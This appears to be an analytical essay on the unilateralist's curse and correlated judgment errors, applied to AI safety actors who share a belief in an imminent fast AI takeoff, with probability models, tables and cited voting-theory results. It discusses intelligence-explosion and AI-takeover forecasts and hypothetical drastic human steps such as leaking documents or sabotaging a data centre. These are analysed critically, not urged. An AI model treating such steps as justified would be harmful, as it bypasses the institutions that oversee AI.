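# The unilateralist's curse when AI safety actors share one view of a fast takeoff

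## The unilateralist's curse and the belief in a fast AI takeoff

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take a risky step too often when any one of its well-meaning members can take it alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give the standard account in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The cause in their account is disagreement about how much good the step would do, rather than selfishness or recklessness. The member who overrates the step most is the one who takes it.

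That account treats the members as judging separately, which may be a poor description of the AI safety community, the loosely connected researchers, funders, forecasters and forum writers who work on catastrophic risk from AI. Many of them expect AI to improve extremely fast, and soon, and they draw on much the same evidence and arguments. Their agreement could mean that they share a mistake, but people who have read the same good evidence should also agree.

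Suppose five employees of an AI company each have a copy of confidential documents about its most advanced system. Any of them could post the documents online, and nobody could take them back. All five want what is best for the world, and all five believe that within months AI will start improving faster than any government can respond. Publication might alert the public in time, but it might also give rival developers details that help them go even faster. Four of the five conclude, narrowly, that publication would do more harm than good. The fifth disagrees and posts the documents.

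### The model

Bostrom and colleagues describe such cases with a simple probability model. Each of N agents can take the step alone. The step's true value for the common good is V\*, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each agent sees only an estimate of this value, V\* plus a random error d, and the errors are independent of one another. F is the distribution function of the errors, so F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. Each agent acts if their estimate is above zero.

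When the step is harmful, an agent holds back as long as their error is smaller than −V\*, which has probability F(−V\*). For nothing to happen, all N agents have to hold back. Because the errors are independent, the chance of that is F(−V\*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that somebody acts is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V\*)^N

Take V\* = −1, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The harm is then about as large as a typical misjudgment. A lone agent goes wrong only with an error above 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The risk climbs quickly with the number of agents, and even a step twice as harmful becomes fairly likely in a large group:

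| Agents able to act | Chance that someone acts, V\* = −1 | Chance that someone acts, V\* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

Twenty is a realistic number of actors. In one of the paper's examples, twenty technologically advanced nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead.

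Agents in this model underrate the step as often as they overrate it. The group's bias toward acting comes entirely from the rule that any one agent may act. If the step is good, with V\* = +1, five agents miss the opportunity only if all five are too pessimistic, which happens about once in ten thousand cases. The curse also works in reverse. If any one member can veto a project, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group blocks too many good projects.

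### The opposite of a jury

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a much more encouraging result about groups. Suppose a question has a right answer, each voter is more likely than not to find it, and the voters' mistakes are independent. Then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where the bias becomes clear after enough tosses.

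Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the "obverse" of Condorcet's theorem. Both results assume independent errors. In a vote or an average, errors in opposite directions cancel. When anyone can act alone, only the highest estimate matters, so errors don't cancel, and that estimate tends to be further above the true value in larger groups. With the normal errors used above, the highest of five estimates is on average about 1.2 above the true value, and the highest of twenty is about 1.9 above. The average of twenty estimates is typically off by about 0.2.

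So a group can be wise collectively and still be dangerous if any member can act alone. With five agents and V\* = −1, someone takes the step 58% of the time if one agent is enough, but about 3% of the time if three must agree first.

### The principle of conformity

The three authors derive a moral rule from this, the principle of conformity. Under this principle, people who act for the common good in such a situation should lower their likelihood of acting alone to the level at which the group would no longer act too often if everyone did the same. The authors offer several ways to comply and don't claim that any of them is best in every situation.

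The most natural remedy is for the agents to talk to each other. If five agents pool their data and reasoning and act on the average of their estimates, they take a step with V\* = −1 only about 1% of the time. But the agents may not know who the others are, and sharing the information is sometimes dangerous in itself. People also continue to disagree after a full briefing.

An agent who can't talk to the others can require a higher estimate of a step's value before acting. Experienced auction bidders similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner tends to be whoever overvalued it most. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the right threshold when V\* is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two agents should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four agents only on an estimate above about 1. With four agents and V\* = −1, the higher threshold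 cuts the chance of a mistake from 50% to 9%. But when V\* = +1, the four agents fail to take a good step about 6% of the time, while four naive agents would almost never miss it.

*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the reasoning behind such caution using a 1998 result by Feddersen and Pesendorfer. Imagine five people who each get a private hint about whether publishing a risky paper would be good. The hints are right three times in four, and beforehand the odds are even. One person gets a favourable hint. Their choice matters only if the other four stay silent, and if everybody follows their own hint, that silence means four unfavourable hints. The chance that publication is good is then 1 in 28, so the person should keep quiet. But if everyone reasons like this, people with favourable hints also stay silent, so silence no longer shows that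 the others' hints were unfavourable and is no longer a reason to keep quiet. The stable solution is for each person with a favourable hint to publish only some of the time. In a group of fifteen, that person should publish with a probability of about 15%.

Few people will do that calculation, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that it is usually feasible. Their remaining remedies therefore restrict people's actions without trying to change their beliefs, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". One norm is to defer to existing laws, customs and institutions where these would prevent the problem. Another is to hold a majority vote among those able to act and abide by it. Where a vote is impossible, an agent can imagine one and act only if the majority would be in favour. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of the five decide, brings the risk back down to one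 person's 16%.

A vote requires deciding who gets to vote. Leaving out people who could have acquired the power to act, but didn't because they thought acting was a bad idea, biases the vote towards action. In the case of the confidential documents, the voters might be the five employees, everyone competent to judge, or everyone whom publication would affect. The last group is most of humanity, who can't vote on documents they haven't seen.

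Society often already has safeguards against the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, since later stages of testing exist to catch the danger. On this view, the curse matters most where such safeguards are missing: unlikely but enormous disasters, badly regulated areas and new technologies. Armstrong puts future AI in all three categories.

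### What a fast takeoff is, and why it seems to call for drastic action

A takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months or less, too little time for institutions to respond. Bostrom defined "fast" more narrowly in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as minutes to days, and called months or years "moderate", as the reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* explains. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, his end point was an intellect far beyond all of present humanity combined. A report from the funder Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from an earlier point, when AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, to the point when it can readily do 100%.

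The main proposed cause of a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for an acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. AI systems would take over the work of AI researchers, enlarging the research workforce. That workforce would build better systems, which would enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues think such a loop is possible, based on evidence they call preliminary.

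How fast a takeoff goes is separate from when it starts. Someone could expect human-level AI next year followed by decades of gradual change, or in 2050 followed by a transformation within weeks. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, suspects that the real disagreement is now about speed. Many people who worry little about AI catastrophe also expect human-level AI soon, but they think it will change the physical world slowly. Cotra observes that the people with the very earliest dates often use a less demanding definition of "human-level" AI, so they expect a longer gap between it and superintelligence.

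The five employees believe that takeoff will start early and move fast, and real people now hold something close to that position. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. Before the update, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They revised their forecasts in response to an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI.

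*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how the same METR report led many others to revise their dates. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was among those with new predictions. He thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Many people remained sceptical. That so many people changed their predictions because of one report is some evidence that their views share a source, but not that the report is wrong.

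Believing that a fast takeoff is imminent can make a drastic step look worthwhile. Suppose the step would be worth +4 if a fast takeoff is about to begin, because it might avert a catastrophe, and −2 if not, because it would only do damage. The step then looks worthwhile to anyone who puts the chance of an imminent fast takeoff above one in three. At 20% its expected value is −0.8, and at 80% it is +2.8. The belief also weakens the usual reasons for patience. Waiting for more evidence normally does little harm, but here it may mean losing the only chance to act. Deferring to institutions makes little sense if they will act too late. Ruining one's career matters less if ordinary careers will last only another year.

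People who expect a fast takeoff can still disagree about what to do. Chan and colleagues also warn of a narrow window for action, and conclude that governments should prepare now by requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, developing ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, and having plans ready before it starts. They list preemptive action among the dangers, because a state that fears a rival's lead may strike or threaten first. Someone who fully accepts their forecast could reasonably spend the remaining months trying to get a reporting law passed.

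### What the authors say about dependence

The formula for P holds only if people's errors are independent. If five people take their probability of a fast takeoff from the same forecast, their errors are not independent. Bostrom and colleagues knew that errors in real groups are correlated, but they discussed this mostly in passing.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas discuss shared bias most fully in the notes to an earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013). They consider a group whose typical estimate is too high, for instance because of optimism bias. Such a group is more likely to act wrongly, and even a single member might well take a strongly harmful step, but they call this "unrelated to the curse". They have a point as a matter of definition, since the curse is the extra risk that comes from having many agents, and a bias common to all of them would also mislead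 one agent deciding alone. The distinction is less helpful to an employee deciding whether to act, because the harm is the same but the remedy may differ. Setting a higher bar for action to correct for being the most optimistic of five people does not correct for all five being too optimistic.

In another note, Bostrom and colleagues concede that real agents will probably have "non-independent information", different starting beliefs, and no clear idea of how many others could act. They say the model could account for this but would become far more complex, and they did not build that version.

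In the main text of the published article, Bostrom and colleagues write that a majority vote reduces systematic bias, provided that individual biases are "at least partially independent". This condition is weaker than full independence, and the 2013 notes cite work by Krishna Ladha showing that majority voting can still work when votes are somewhat correlated. The article provides no evidence on how much correlation exists among people who think about AI takeoff, which is an empirical question.

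Keeping people apart would not restore independence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, voters who never speak to each other still make correlated mistakes if they rely on the same evidence, concepts or methods. This complicates Armstrong's argument about unlikely disasters. He expects the curse to be stronger there because data are scarce and conclusions depend on models, which leads actors to very different views. But if the actors all use the same few models, they could just as well reach the same view when data are scarce.

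A commenter on the LessWrong post *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* describes how a shared source of opinion can make a head count misleading. If 90% of a population takes its opinion on some topic from one guru, acting on that opinion looks like the will of the majority, and anyone who objects looks like the unilateralist. This is so even if the other 10% belong to many different traditions and have separately concluded that the guru is mistaken. The guru may be right, and the 90% may have chosen well whom to follow, but the size of the majority doesn't show whether the guru is right.

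## What shared error does to the curse

In the standard model each person's estimate misses the truth by a single random error of their own. To let people be wrong together, that error has to be split in two. The shared error is the part that everyone in the group has in common, for instance because all five employees took their probability of a fast takeoff from the same forecast. The individual error is the part peculiar to one judge, such as the employee who misread a table. The estimate of agent i becomes

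estimateᵢ = V\* + √ρ·S + √(1−ρ)·eᵢ

V\* is still the true value of the step. S is the shared error, drawn once and included in everyone's estimate, and eᵢ is the individual error, drawn separately for each person. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error correlation ρ sets their relative weights, from ρ = 0, where people's errors are independent, to ρ = 1, where everyone makes the same error.

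The square roots keep the spread of each person's total error the same whatever ρ is. A lone agent facing a step with V\* = −1 still goes wrong 16% of the time, so any change in the group's behaviour comes only from the dependence between members' errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses the same construction, which credit-risk analysts call the Vasicek model.

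### Rarer mistakes that more people make

With five agents, V\* = −1, ρ = 0.5 and a shared error of zero, an agent acts only if their individual error is unusually high. Each agent has an 8% chance of acting, and the chance that at least one does is 34%. If the shared error is one standard deviation too optimistic (S = 1), each agent's chance of acting rises to 34%, and the chance that at least one acts rises to 87%. If the shared error is one standard deviation too pessimistic (S = −1), the chance that at least one acts is 4%. Averaged over all values of S, that chance is 41%, compared with 58% when errors are independent.

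In general, with F now the standard normal distribution function and E the average over S,

P = 1 − E[ F( (−V\* − √ρ·S) / √(1−ρ) )^N ]

The last column below shows the chance that most members of a very large group wrongly favour the step.

| Error correlation ρ | At least one of 5 acts | At least one of 20 acts | Majority of a very large group is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 97% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 82% | 2% |
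| 0.5 | 41% | 65% | 8% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 47% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 34% | 15% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Shared error weakens the unilateralist's curse because it concentrates mistakes on fewer occasions. Each of five agents wrongly favours the step 16% of the time at every value of ρ, so on average 0.8 of them are wrong. Independent errors are spread over many occasions, usually one agent at a time, and one mistaken agent is enough for the step to be taken. Correlation makes the agents more likely to be wrong together, which leaves more occasions when none of them is wrong. The chance that all five wrongly favour the step rises from about one in ten thousand at ρ = 0 to 1.5% at ρ = 0.5.

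How much this helps depends on the step. A second leak of the same documents does little further harm, so the harm depends mostly on whether anybody leaks them. If each act did its own damage, as separate acts of sabotage would, the expected harm would be the same at ρ = 0.9 as at ρ = 0, because the expected number of people acting is the same.

Li and Hai prove that when one approval suffices, the chance of approval always falls as ρ rises, as it does in the middle columns. They also prove that the curse persists at any ρ below 1, because someone will almost certainly act if the group is large enough. Twenty people with ρ = 0.9 still take the harmful step about twice as often as one person would.

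The same bunching affects good steps. With V\* = +1, five independent agents almost never all miss the opportunity. At ρ = 0.5, all five miss it 1.5% of the time, because a shared error can also make everyone too cautious. A group that thinks alike therefore loses part of the advantage of letting anyone act, which is that somebody will see a good opportunity.

### The majority vote gets worse

In a vote, individual errors tend to cancel, but the shared error doesn't, because it has the same sign for everyone. In a very large group, the individual errors disappear from the average, leaving V\* + √ρ·S. With V\* = −1, the majority is wrong whenever √ρ·S exceeds 1, and adding more voters doesn't change that. The probability that the majority is wrong is then F(−1/√ρ), which gives the last column of the table.

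A vote is still far better than letting any member act alone. At ρ = 0.5, a majority of five wrongly favours the step 11% of the time, while at least one of the five would act 41% of the time. But the same vote would be wrong only 3% of the time if errors were independent, and at ρ = 0.9 even a vote of thousands is hardly safer than asking one member at random.

Li and Hai measured ρ for 28 language models, which cast 174,384 votes on questions such as whether a computer program was correct or whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The median correlation between repeated answers from the same model to the same question was 1.00. Open-weight models (those with downloadable parameters) from different families still had an average correlation of about 0.6. At that correlation, a majority vote in a very large group would wrongly favour the step with V\* = −1 about 10% of the time, against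 16% for a single judge. The models were answering questions with known answers, so the result is weak evidence about human forecasters, but it is a reason not to assume that judges with different makers have independent errors.

### How much correlation a majority vote can bear

Krishna Ladha's 1992 article on correlated votes contains two kinds of result, and they tolerate very different amounts of correlation.

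*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) summarises Ladha's more modest result, which gives conditions on the voters' average competence and overall dependence under which the majority still does better than the average voter. The shared-error model is consistent with this, since even at ρ = 0.9 a very large majority is slightly more reliable than one person. Ladha also found that negative correlation between groups can raise accuracy, even if some voters are poorly informed, because one group's mistakes then tend to coincide with another group's correct votes.

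Condorcet's stronger claim is that a large enough majority is almost never wrong. According to Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Ladha showed that this still holds as long as the average covariance between voters is small enough. Covariance measures how far two votes move together, and the average is taken over all pairs of voters. Pivato extends the result to many other voting rules, provided the average covariance shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

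Whether it shrinks depends on how people come to agree. Suppose a thousand people form their views in discussion circles of ten. Errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a circle and are independent across circles. Most pairs of people belong to different circles, so the average correlation is below 0.005, and the majority almost never favours a step with V\* = −1. Now suppose instead that all thousand read one report, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, the same as within a circle. The majority is then wrong about 8% of the time, and would be even if there were a million of them.

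Bostrom and colleagues cite Ladha to reassure readers about voting. Their reassurance holds for the circles, at least once there are many of them, but is too optimistic for a community with one dominant source.

Other research on common sources finds the same ceiling on group accuracy using different models. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, study jurors whose votes depend on the truth only through evidence they have all seen. However many jurors there are, the jury can't be more reliable than that evidence. In an earlier model by Boland and colleagues, an opinion leader influences the voters, and a single influential leader is enough to cap the whole group's accuracy.

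*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates the opinion-leader model into covariance and correlation. In a simple version, each voter copies the leader with probability c and otherwise judges alone, and the leader is exactly as reliable as everyone else. The correlation between any two votes is then c². If c is 0.53, the correlation is 0.28, the same as between two yes-or-no votes in the shared-error model at ρ = 0.5. Votes are less correlated than the estimates behind them. The curse is about equally strong in both models, with at least one of five acting 43% of the time when there is a leader and 41% when error is shared. But in a very large group with a leader, the majority is wrong whenever the leader is. This happens 16% of the time, twice the 8% in the table for shared error.

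A single correlation therefore doesn't determine how well a group will vote, a point Braha and de Aguiar credit to Kaniovski (2010). The correlation may also differ between good and bad steps. For example, bad steps might tend to win support through one persuasive but mistaken argument, while good steps win it for many separate reasons. Li and Hai show that near-unanimous support can then be weaker evidence for a step than a smaller majority, because the mistaken argument would produce near-unanimity.

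### When the shared mistake has already happened

So far the shared error has been a random draw, as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. In a community that has already made up its mind, the shared error is a fixed bias, b, which may be large. Each member's estimate is now V\* + b plus an individual error with standard deviation 1.

The bias can come directly from a forecast. The step in the earlier example is worth +4 if a fast takeoff is about to begin and −2 if not. If the probability of such a takeoff is one in six on the best reading of the evidence, the step has an expected value of −1. If everyone in the community believes the probability is one in three, they all overrate the step by 1. If they believe it is 42%, they overrate the step by about 1.5, and it looks worthwhile to a typical member.

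| Shared bias b | One agent acts | At least one of 5 acts | Majority of 5 is wrong | Majority of a very large group is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 58% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 84% | 17% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 97% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 99.7% | 83% | 100% |

When the bias b is smaller than the harm, Condorcet's jury theorem applies, and a large enough group gets the answer right. At b = 1, where the bias equals the harm, a vote is no better than a coin toss. Above that, the typical member votes the wrong way, so adding voters makes the outcome worse. With b = 1.5, a majority vote is wrong 83% of the time in a group of 5 and about 98% of the time in a group of 25.

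The curse is also worse here than in the standard model, where correlation seemed to weaken it. With b = 1, at least one of five agents acts 97% of the time instead of 58%. Much of that increase comes from the bias itself, since even a single agent with this bias acts half the time.

A bias towards caution has the opposite effect. With b = −1, each person acts 2% of the time, and at least one of five acts 11% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse could help such a group by offsetting its excessive pessimism, though they think this may be rare.

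### Why the two versions disagree

The two versions seem to give opposite advice because they answer different questions. If the shared error is random, correlation makes unilateral action rarer and a vote is still worth holding. If the error is fixed and large, someone will almost certainly act and a vote makes matters worse. The same confusion between questions has arisen in the literature on juries.

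Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, distinguishes a fixed problem from a variable one. A particular court case is a fixed problem, in which all the judges have seen the same witnesses and fingerprints. Once these shared influences are held fixed, only private factors such as a bad night's sleep make the votes differ, so it is reasonable to treat the votes as independent. But nobody can be sure that the judges are competent in this case, because the evidence may be misleading. For example, an innocent defendant may have confessed to protect someone else. An observer would have to know already who is guilty to know that the evidence misleads.

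If we pick a case at random from all those the court hears, the judges are competent on average, because most evidence isn't misleading, but their votes are no longer independent. If 99 out of 100 judges get a case wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the last one probably got it wrong too. Condorcet's theorem requires both competence and independence, and Dietrich argues that each way of framing the problem justifies only one of them.

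In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), a government asks its economic advisers whether a recession is coming, and keeps them apart so that they can't influence one another. They still share published data and theories, so on some questions most of them will be misled. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are difficult, and each adviser is right 99% of the time on the easy ones and 49% of the time on the difficult ones. One adviser is then right 74% of the time overall, but the majority of a very large panel is right only about half the time, because it is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the difficult ones.

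This example is deliberately extreme. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups do better on average if strongly misleading questions are rarer than equally clear ones, although their accuracy levels off at the share of questions that are easy. In the figures above, at ρ = 0.5, going from five voters to very many lowers the average risk of a wrong majority from 11% to 8%, but raises it from 83% to 100% if the community happens to have a bias of 1.5.

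The two versions are therefore compatible. The random version gives the risk before anyone knows the size of the shared error, and the fixed version describes what happens once that size is set. The 8% is the probability that the shared error exceeds the harm, in which case a large vote is sure to fail.

For a community with a common worldview, the fixed version is the better guide to what its members will do. They are judging one question, and they already have their main sources. If they are wrong that a fast takeoff is imminent, the same error affects every drastic step they consider because of that belief, whether leaking documents this month or sabotaging a data centre the next. Their mistakes therefore won't average out over time, and they are in effect making one big bet. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar observation about history. They ask how defying authority could have paid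 off so often if it was irrational, and suggest that correlated gambles on science and innovation may amount to one big bet that happened to win.

But no member knows what b is, so an honest member has to treat it as uncertain. The random version is better for that purpose, though it assumes that the community is as likely to err towards caution as towards action. If people tend to join because they already find the case for urgency convincing, the average shared error could well be above zero.

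### Shared evidence can also make everyone more accurate

The calculations with ρ keep each person's total error the same size as the correlation rises, but reading the same good evidence may also make the errors smaller. Suppose a thorough report halves everyone's error, and all five employees rely on it so completely that their remaining errors are identical. The chance that any of them takes a step with V\* = −1 is then about 2%, compared with 58% for five people with independent errors of the original size.

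Dietrich and Spiekermann make this case for discussion before a vote. Discussion may lead people to share evidence and theories, which makes their errors more dependent, but it can also make a difficult question easy. Keeping people apart to protect their independence would lose that benefit.

We can't tell from agreement alone which of these has happened. Suppose the values of possible steps vary with a standard deviation of 1. Two people whose errors are independent and also have a standard deviation of 1 will have estimates with a correlation of 0.5, because both estimates depend on the true value. In the forecast example, the right probability may be 42% rather than one in six. The step would then be worth +0.5, and people outside the community would be underrating it.

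### Being the only one willing to act

A rational agent can also defend against the curse by asking what it would imply if they were decisive, meaning the only one willing to act. This defence is based on Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result. In the earlier example of five people with hints, the silence of the other four cut the chance that publication is good to 1 in 28.

The calculation treats the silence of four colleagues as four separate pieces of evidence. If all four got their hint from the same source, their silence counts as only one unfavourable hint. That hint cancels the person's own favourable one, leaving a 50% chance that publication is good. So shared error gives a dissenter less reason to defer to the group, but only if the dissenter's information is separate. If it comes from the same source as everybody else's, the dissenter has probably misread it.

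The extra caution that comes from being one of many should therefore shrink as ρ rises. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that four agents with independent errors should each act only on an estimate above about 1. At ρ = 1, the right threshold in their example is zero, the same as for a lone agent, because nobody can be more optimistic than the others. An agent who follows this advice correctly will be less cautious in a like-minded group, even though the whole group may be wrong.

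Comparing one's estimate with the others' corrects only for individual error. All the estimates contain the same shared error S, so together they can reveal the sum V\* + √ρ·S but not how much of it is the step's true value, V\*. Suppose that, before anyone investigates, the value of a step is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A member then learns that the estimates of a very large group average +1. If the errors are independent, the step is certainly worth 1. At ρ = 0.5, the best guess is 0.67, and there is a 12% chance that the step is harmful. At ρ = 0.9, the best guess is 0.53, and the chance of harm is 22%. Asking more members wouldn't change these figures.

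The test is least useful when the shared error is large. An employee who alone wants to publish has an obvious reason to hesitate. But if a shared forecast has convinced all five employees, each will find that the others agree, and none will look like an outlier.

More sophisticated reasoning doesn't remove the problem. Pivato cites a 1998 theorem by McLennan which implies that, if voters all want the group to be right, the strategies that make it right most often are also a stable solution, even when their information is correlated. So the members could in principle settle on the best available rule. But Li and Hai prove that when errors are positively correlated in both good and bad cases, every rule that uses only the members' votes leaves a risk of error that doesn't shrink to zero, however large the group. Reducing the risk below that level requires information from outside the votes,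 such as a direct check of the forecast everyone relied on, or an estimate from a competent judge who never used it.

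## How much many agreeing judges, and one outsider, are worth

Twenty people who agree that a fast takeoff is imminent might provide as much evidence as twenty independent judges, or little more than one. A short formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges if we know how strongly the people's errors are correlated. When members of a community add less to one another's evidence, they gain more from a competent judge who never used their sources.

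### The effective number of judges

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as that of the correlated group. Take n judges whose errors each have a variance (average squared error) of 1, and let any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The sum of the errors has a variance of n, 1 for each judge, plus ρ for each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs of judges. Averaging divides the sum by n and its variance by n², so the average has a variance of

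(1 + (n−1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent judges has a variance of 1/m. The two variances are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Clemen and Winkler introduced the idea that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. They call the upper limits "remarkably low".

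| Error correlation ρ | 5 judges count as | 20 judges count as | Ceiling for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.11 |

At ρ = 0.6, the second judge adds the equivalent of a quarter of an independent judge, and all the judges after the fifth combined add only about a fifth.

The 0.6 is an illustration, roughly what Li and Hai found between families of language models. Nobody can measure the correlation of errors about a fast takeoff before knowing whether one happens, and agreement between forecasts doesn't reveal it. The missing measurement matters because the pooled result is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence, as *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* points out.

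### Adding one outsider

An outside judge is someone who is competent to assess the question and did not form their view from the community's sources. Suppose an outside judge joins the twenty insiders, is exactly as accurate as each of them, and makes errors unrelated to theirs.

The best weights are proportional to precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The insiders' average has a variance of 0.62, so its precision is about 1.6, while the outsider's precision is 1. The outsider should therefore get about 38% of the weight and each insider about 3%, which makes one outsider worth about twelve insiders. Adding the outsider reduces the variance of the combined estimate from 0.62 to 0.38, while adding twenty more insiders instead would reduce it only to 0.61.

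For a step with V\* = −1, the insiders' average wrongly favours action about 10% of the time. Adding the outsider cuts this to 5%, but only if the group gives the outsider the right weight. If all 21 people count equally, the variance falls only to 0.56, and the group loses most of the benefit.

An outsider can deserve more weight than any single insider even if the insiders know far more about AI. If the outsider's typical error is twice as large as an insider's, the outsider's best weight falls to about 13%, still three times an insider's weight of about 4%. The combined variance is 0.54, lower than could be achieved by adding any number of insiders instead. The same weights apply if the outsider is as accurate as before and the insiders have halved their errors by reading better evidence, because only the ratio of the errors matters.

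| Added to the twenty insiders | Variance with the best weighting |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.62 |
| Any number of insiders | at least 0.60 |
| One outsider | 0.38 |
| One outsider with twice the typical error | 0.54 |
| One outsider with an error correlation of 0.3 with each insider | 0.52 |
| Five outsiders, all independent | 0.15 |
| Five outsiders with ρ = 0.6 among themselves | 0.32 |

The advantage shrinks quickly when outsiders aren't fully independent, as the last three rows show. An economist who follows AI through the community's newsletters is only partly an outside judge. Five economists who all extrapolate from past growth rates share an error of their own, so the other four add little to the first.

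An unnoticed bias is worse. Suppose outsiders systematically underestimate how much AI can change, and the group still gives one of them 38% of the weight. If the bias is larger than about 1.3 times a typical individual error, adding the outsider makes the estimate less accurate on average. Insiders who dismiss all outside critics are implicitly assuming a bias of about this size. They may be right, but the outsiders' forecasting record is better evidence of whether they are that biased than their disagreement with insiders.

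The advantage also depends on knowing roughly how good the outsider is. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) reviews work by Bovens and Hartmann on whether to repeat a test with the same instrument or switch to another. A second instrument usually provides stronger confirmation. But if we don't know whether the first one works, getting the same result again is evidence that it isn't just producing noise, which can make repeating the test more valuable than switching. A community that has never checked its own methods might likewise learn more from repeating its analysis than from an outsider of unknown ability.

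### When everyone has seen the same evidence

The formula takes ρ as given. In Dietrich and List's jury model, the jurors' judgments are dependent because they share the same evidence, and that evidence limits how accurate the jury can be. A bigger jury would know more if each juror could inspect the crime scene from a different angle, but extra jurors in a courtroom bring no new evidence. Dietrich and List argue that many expert panels are in the same position.

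The model includes an ideal observer, who draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence alone. Each juror reaches that conclusion more than half the time, and one juror's failure to reach it doesn't make another's more likely. The majority of a large jury therefore almost always agrees with the ideal observer. But the ideal observer can be wrong when the evidence is misleading, for example when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. So as the jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

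This also limits what anyone can learn from a unanimous verdict. Suppose the chance of an imminent fast takeoff is one in six before anyone looks at the evidence, and the evidence points the right way nine times in ten. Twenty people look at the same evidence, each interprets it correctly 60% of the time, and all twenty conclude that a fast takeoff is imminent. By Dietrich and List's formula, the chance that they are right is 64%, and it would still be 64% if twenty million people agreed. If the twenty had instead worked from separate evidence, each with a 60% chance of being right, their agreement would have raised the probability to 99.8%.

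In a very large group, even a unanimous verdict supports a conclusion no more strongly than the 60% majority we would expect. We can learn from either result which way the evidence points, but not whether that evidence is misleading.

Many people revised their forecasts in 2026 because of the same METR estimate. If it overstates how much AI is speeding up AI research, they will all overrate the chance of a fast takeoff, however carefully they read it. A second measurement by a different method would help more than another thousand readers of the first.

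It is hard to say how often such evidence misleads people. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives a reason to think it does so less than half the time. People who noticed they were usually wrong could reverse their opinions and usually be right. But noticing this requires feedback, which weather forecasters get every day. A fast takeoff would happen at most once, so feedback has to come from forecasts of smaller steps in AI progress.

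### Why members of a community agree

Dietrich and Spiekermann trace dependence to common causes, meaning anything that influences more than one person's opinion. These can include things other than evidence, such as sunny weather, which might make all the jurors more lenient.

Shared facts are the most obvious common cause in the AI safety community, and new data are the natural check on them. Shared arguments need a different check, because two forecasters with separate data will make the same mistake if both wrongly assume that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the speed of research. More data on the number of researchers won't reveal the error, but someone with a different model of how research works might notice it.

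An opinion leader's view directly causes other people's views. If the followers simply copy the leader, it makes sense to examine the leader's reasons and count the shared view only once.

People may also agree because the group attracts only those who already agree. This can happen even if they never influenced one another and their errors are independent. Suppose a thousand people separately assess a step with V\* = −1, and those who find it worthwhile then form a group to discuss it. Using the normal errors from the standard model, about 160 people join. Their average estimate is about +0.5, so they overrate the step by 1.5. The formula for the effective number of judges doesn't account for this bias, because it assumes that errors average zero.

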